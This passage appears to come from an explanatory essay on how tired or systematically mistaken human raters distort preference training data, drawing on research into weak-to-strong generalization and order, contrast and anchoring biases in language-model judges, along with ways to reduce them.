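Random lapses are less harmful, but they don't always cancel completely. Suppose raters prefer A 90% of the time when alert, but flip a coin on a fifth of the pairs. The learned preference falls to 82%, however many labels there are. The model still learns that A is better, but underestimates by how much. Lapses cancel fully only if they are as likely to strengthen a preference as to weaken it, and coin flips always pull towards 50%. A consistent shift can also reverse a close preference, for example from 48% to 51%, which coin flips can't do.

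Shared working conditions make a consistent shift harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the answers of people in the same group. These raters give only about as precise an estimate as 48 independent raters would. The 3-point shift stays the same, but the margin of error on an evenly matched pair grows from about 3 points to about 14.

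Training can then enlarge the shift. Moving a preference from 50% to 53% raises the gap between the two learned scores by 0.12. In the ideal case, this multiplies the finished model's odds of giving the favoured response over the other by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the penalty for moving away from the original model. With λ = 1, the odds rise by 13%. With λ = 0.1, they more than triple, so two responses that would otherwise be equally common appear 77% and 23% of the time.

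These figures are all illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but they haven't measured how raters' states affect real preference data. They are concerned mainly with distress rather than boredom, and predict that raters under sustained strain will favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. But most public evidence of such strain comes from people who screen violent or abusive material, and much less is known about people who compare chatbot replies.

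The audit would check whether preferences change within sessions and over calendar time, after controlling for topic, model version and changes in the instructions. Stable preferences would count against the hypothesis. The most direct test requires company records of what each rater had already seen, which outsiders don't have.

### Which changes would matter?

The formula works for any state, so it can be applied to the drift other researchers have measured. The tweet annotators were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the last of 50 tweets hateful than the first. If the decline was steady, the share of tweets they labeled hateful over the whole batch was about 1.4 points below its starting level. A model that reproduced those labels would flag about 14 fewer tweets per 1,000 than one trained only on labels from the start of a batch.

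Drift would do no harm if Bing's judges became more generous towards every page equally, because it cancels out when a model subtracts one score from another. It causes trouble only if it favours some kinds of page, or if judges see some kinds of page mainly at the end of a session. The problem is worse when chatbot raters run short of time and skip fact-checking, because their mistakes consistently favour fluent answers that contain false claims.

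A project that records when each label was made could give the model the rater's time on task as an extra input during training. When the model is later used, the project could set that input to the point in a session when raters judge best. This would remove the part of the shift that depends on time, but not habits the rater had from the beginning.

### Random mistakes and consistent ones

Models often learn to ignore random errors because nothing in the item predicts them. A tired annotator who presses the wrong key on a glowing review leaves one odd label among thousands of correct ones. But if annotators regularly mistake sarcastic complaints for praise, a model that can recognise sarcasm can learn to make the same error.

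The sarcasm example from the discussion of voting shows how large the difference can be. There, one review in 40 was sarcastic, and annotators misread 20% of those when fresh and 60% when tired. Suppose that a model has plenty of data, can recognise sarcasm, and gives each kind of review its most common label:

| Training labels | Labels that are wrong | Model's answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
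| All from fresh annotators | 2% | 0% |
| Half from fresh annotators, half from tired ones | 2.5% | 0% |
| All from tired annotators who miss sarcasm | 3% | 2.5% |
| All from tired annotators who make extra slips at random | 3% | 0% |

When all the annotators are tired, most labels on sarcastic reviews are wrong, so the model gets every sarcastic review wrong. When half of them are tired, 40% of those labels are wrong, and the model gets every sarcastic review right. The model switches from right to wrong when three quarters of the labels come from tired annotators. Real models don't switch this sharply, and one that chose its answers at random in proportion to the labels would make errors at the same rates as the annotators.

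Researchers study a similar question under the name weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model (the student) learns from a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels and sometimes outperforms it. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, conclude that this happens when the student can't reproduce the supervisor's mistakes without making additional ones. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for some simple models that a student can also compensate for a supervisor that has fitted its own training data too closely.

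An experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) comes closest to directly comparing random and systematic errors. The researchers trained a simple classifier on a strong model's internal features, using three kinds of faulty labels. The first kind came from weak models that used only part of those features, so the classifier could imitate their mistakes perfectly. The second kind were correct labels with random errors added, which the classifier couldn't imitate, and the third kind combined the two. The researchers concluded that the structure of the mistakes plays a major role, in addition to their number. In the paper's main experiments, the strongest student models copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did. Those supervisors were small language models, whose mistakes may be quite unlike a tired person's.

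Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a more exact account for students that learn by a linear rule, such as fitting a straight line. They divide a supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. In the simplest case:

student's error = error it would have with perfect labels + the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent

In one of their examples, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3. In another, supervisors with the same average error produce a student with an error of 6, which is worse than their own. Measuring the supervisors' accuracy wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

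Li and Cai also prove that disagreement between supervisors doesn't reveal an error they all share. Even with unlimited unlabeled data, it may be unclear which supervisor should get more weight. A small set of correct labels can settle this, and the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are rather than on the size of the student. A labeling project could treat early and late labels as two supervisors and use gold items to decide how much weight to give the late ones. The proofs cover only linear learners, so this is worth testing but isn't guaranteed to work. None of the research on weak supervisors used labels from tired people.

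With amplification, errors may also grow from round to round. A model that has learned to skip a check answers subquestions for the next round, and the person who combines those answers may not notice that anything is missing. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano lists several obstacles that he thinks could completely defeat the approach. One is that amplification may magnify some kinds of error in a way that nobody can easily control.

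### Do language models have sessions?

A language model that receives each question in a separate call starts from the same state every time, so answering earlier questions can't make its later answers worse. In this respect it is closer to an idealised copy than any person could be.

But developers often put many items in one prompt, partly to avoid paying for the same instructions repeatedly. The earlier items and the model's answers to them can then affect later answers. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* tested this with passages from a search benchmark. Each batch began with four or eight passages that were either all highly relevant to a query or all irrelevant. The same four or eight fairly relevant passages followed in both cases.

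GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller of two Llama 2 models gave passages lower scores when they followed highly relevant ones. People had shown the same contrast effect when they judged twenty good or poor documents first. The larger Llama 2 model showed it only in the shortest batches, which had four passages in each part. With eight in each part, it gave slightly higher scores after relevant passages. According to the paper's abstract, the contrast effect held for every model and batch length, but the larger Llama 2 model's results contradict this. The experiment also used only ten queries and drew many batches from the same few passages, so the results are probably less likely to carry over to other queries than the very small p-values suggest.

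All four models are old, but newer ones are affected too. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 accept or reject the same 30 research proposals, 200 times each, in random order. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals right after a rejection and 66.6% right after an acceptance. The other two models showed similar patterns.

Part of that 6.4-point gap comes from the design. Every batch contained the same 30 proposals, so after one acceptance there was one fewer acceptable proposal among the remaining 29. Even if the model judged every proposal separately and always gave it the same verdict, the gap would be 3.4 points. The 95% interval for the observed gap, 3.9 to 8.9 points, lies above that, so there is probably a real effect, but it may be only about half as large as it looks. On the log-odds scale the full gap is −0.30,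 between the −0.17 and −0.57 that Mathur and colleagues estimated for people doing two yes-or-no tasks.

Order can affect a model's scores even when it judges one text at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) asked models to rate a text on four or six criteria in a single prompt. In 58 of 60 tests, the score for a criterion depended significantly on its place in the list. When a model compares two texts, the position it favours varies. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) reports that one model favoured the second text in all three of its tasks, another had almost no preference, and a third switched between favouring the first and the second depending on the task.

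Feedback from an earlier judge had a more uniform effect in that study, raising the scores of every model tested. This is a concern for factored cognition because the models in a tree constantly read one another's conclusions. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested the influence of earlier scores by adding a made-up score to the prompt. The researchers chose it at random from below the pass mark and did not tell the model that it was random. They conclude that such scores compromise the independence of later judgments.

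These effects differ from fatigue because they don't have to grow as a batch gets longer. Gemini's tendency to reverse its previous verdict persisted across positions in the batch. In long prompts, models can also make less use of material in the middle than of material at the beginning or end. Their quality would then dip in the middle of the batch, whereas a tired person's would be more likely to fall at the end.

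### Reducing order effects in models

Using a separate call for each item removes the influence of neighbouring items. When items must share a prompt, a developer can run the batch several times in different random orders and average the results. This is impractical with people, because they remember the items and get tired of them.

Instructions can also help, but unpredictably. In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) told three models to act like people with particular personalities, such as someone very open or not at all anxious. They tested ten personalities in eight versions of the task. The contrast effect shrank in 60 of the 80 combinations for the smaller Llama 3 model, 49 for the larger one and 27 for GPT-3.5. One of the two most successful personalities was low in conscientiousness, which suggests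 that the instructions don't work by making the model more careful. Chen and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and a model could eliminate the contrast effect by giving every document the same score.

*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) trains models to depend less on the order of a list, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Other researchers have changed how a model processes a list so that the order can't affect the result.

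Models can also change between sessions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines models that score essays, using measures developed for human examiners, and treats instability between model versions as one of the main things to check. If a company updates the model halfway through a project, all later answers can shift at once. Using the same version throughout prevents this, as long as that version stays available.

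### How much labeling do people still do?

There seems to be no reliable public figure for the share of labeling that people still did in late 2026. Mechanical Turk closed that September, but work can move to other marketplaces. In early December, companies were still advertising for lawyers, doctors and financial specialists to train AI.

Whether a model can replace a human annotator depends on the task. He, Leng and colleagues (2025, *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*) replaced one member of a group of annotators with a language model and checked whether agreement within the group changed. The model passed as a member of the group when rating films, but not when judging the truth of political statements. The second result means only that the researchers couldn't show the model was equivalent to a human annotator. They expected substantial human annotation to remain essential for building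 and checking models, especially in specialised fields.

If people increasingly only check models' answers, they will label fewer items, but each label will have more influence. Approving answers all day is also the kind of repetitive work in which it is easiest to skip a check, and a developer who treats the approved answers as correct may not notice the skipped checks.
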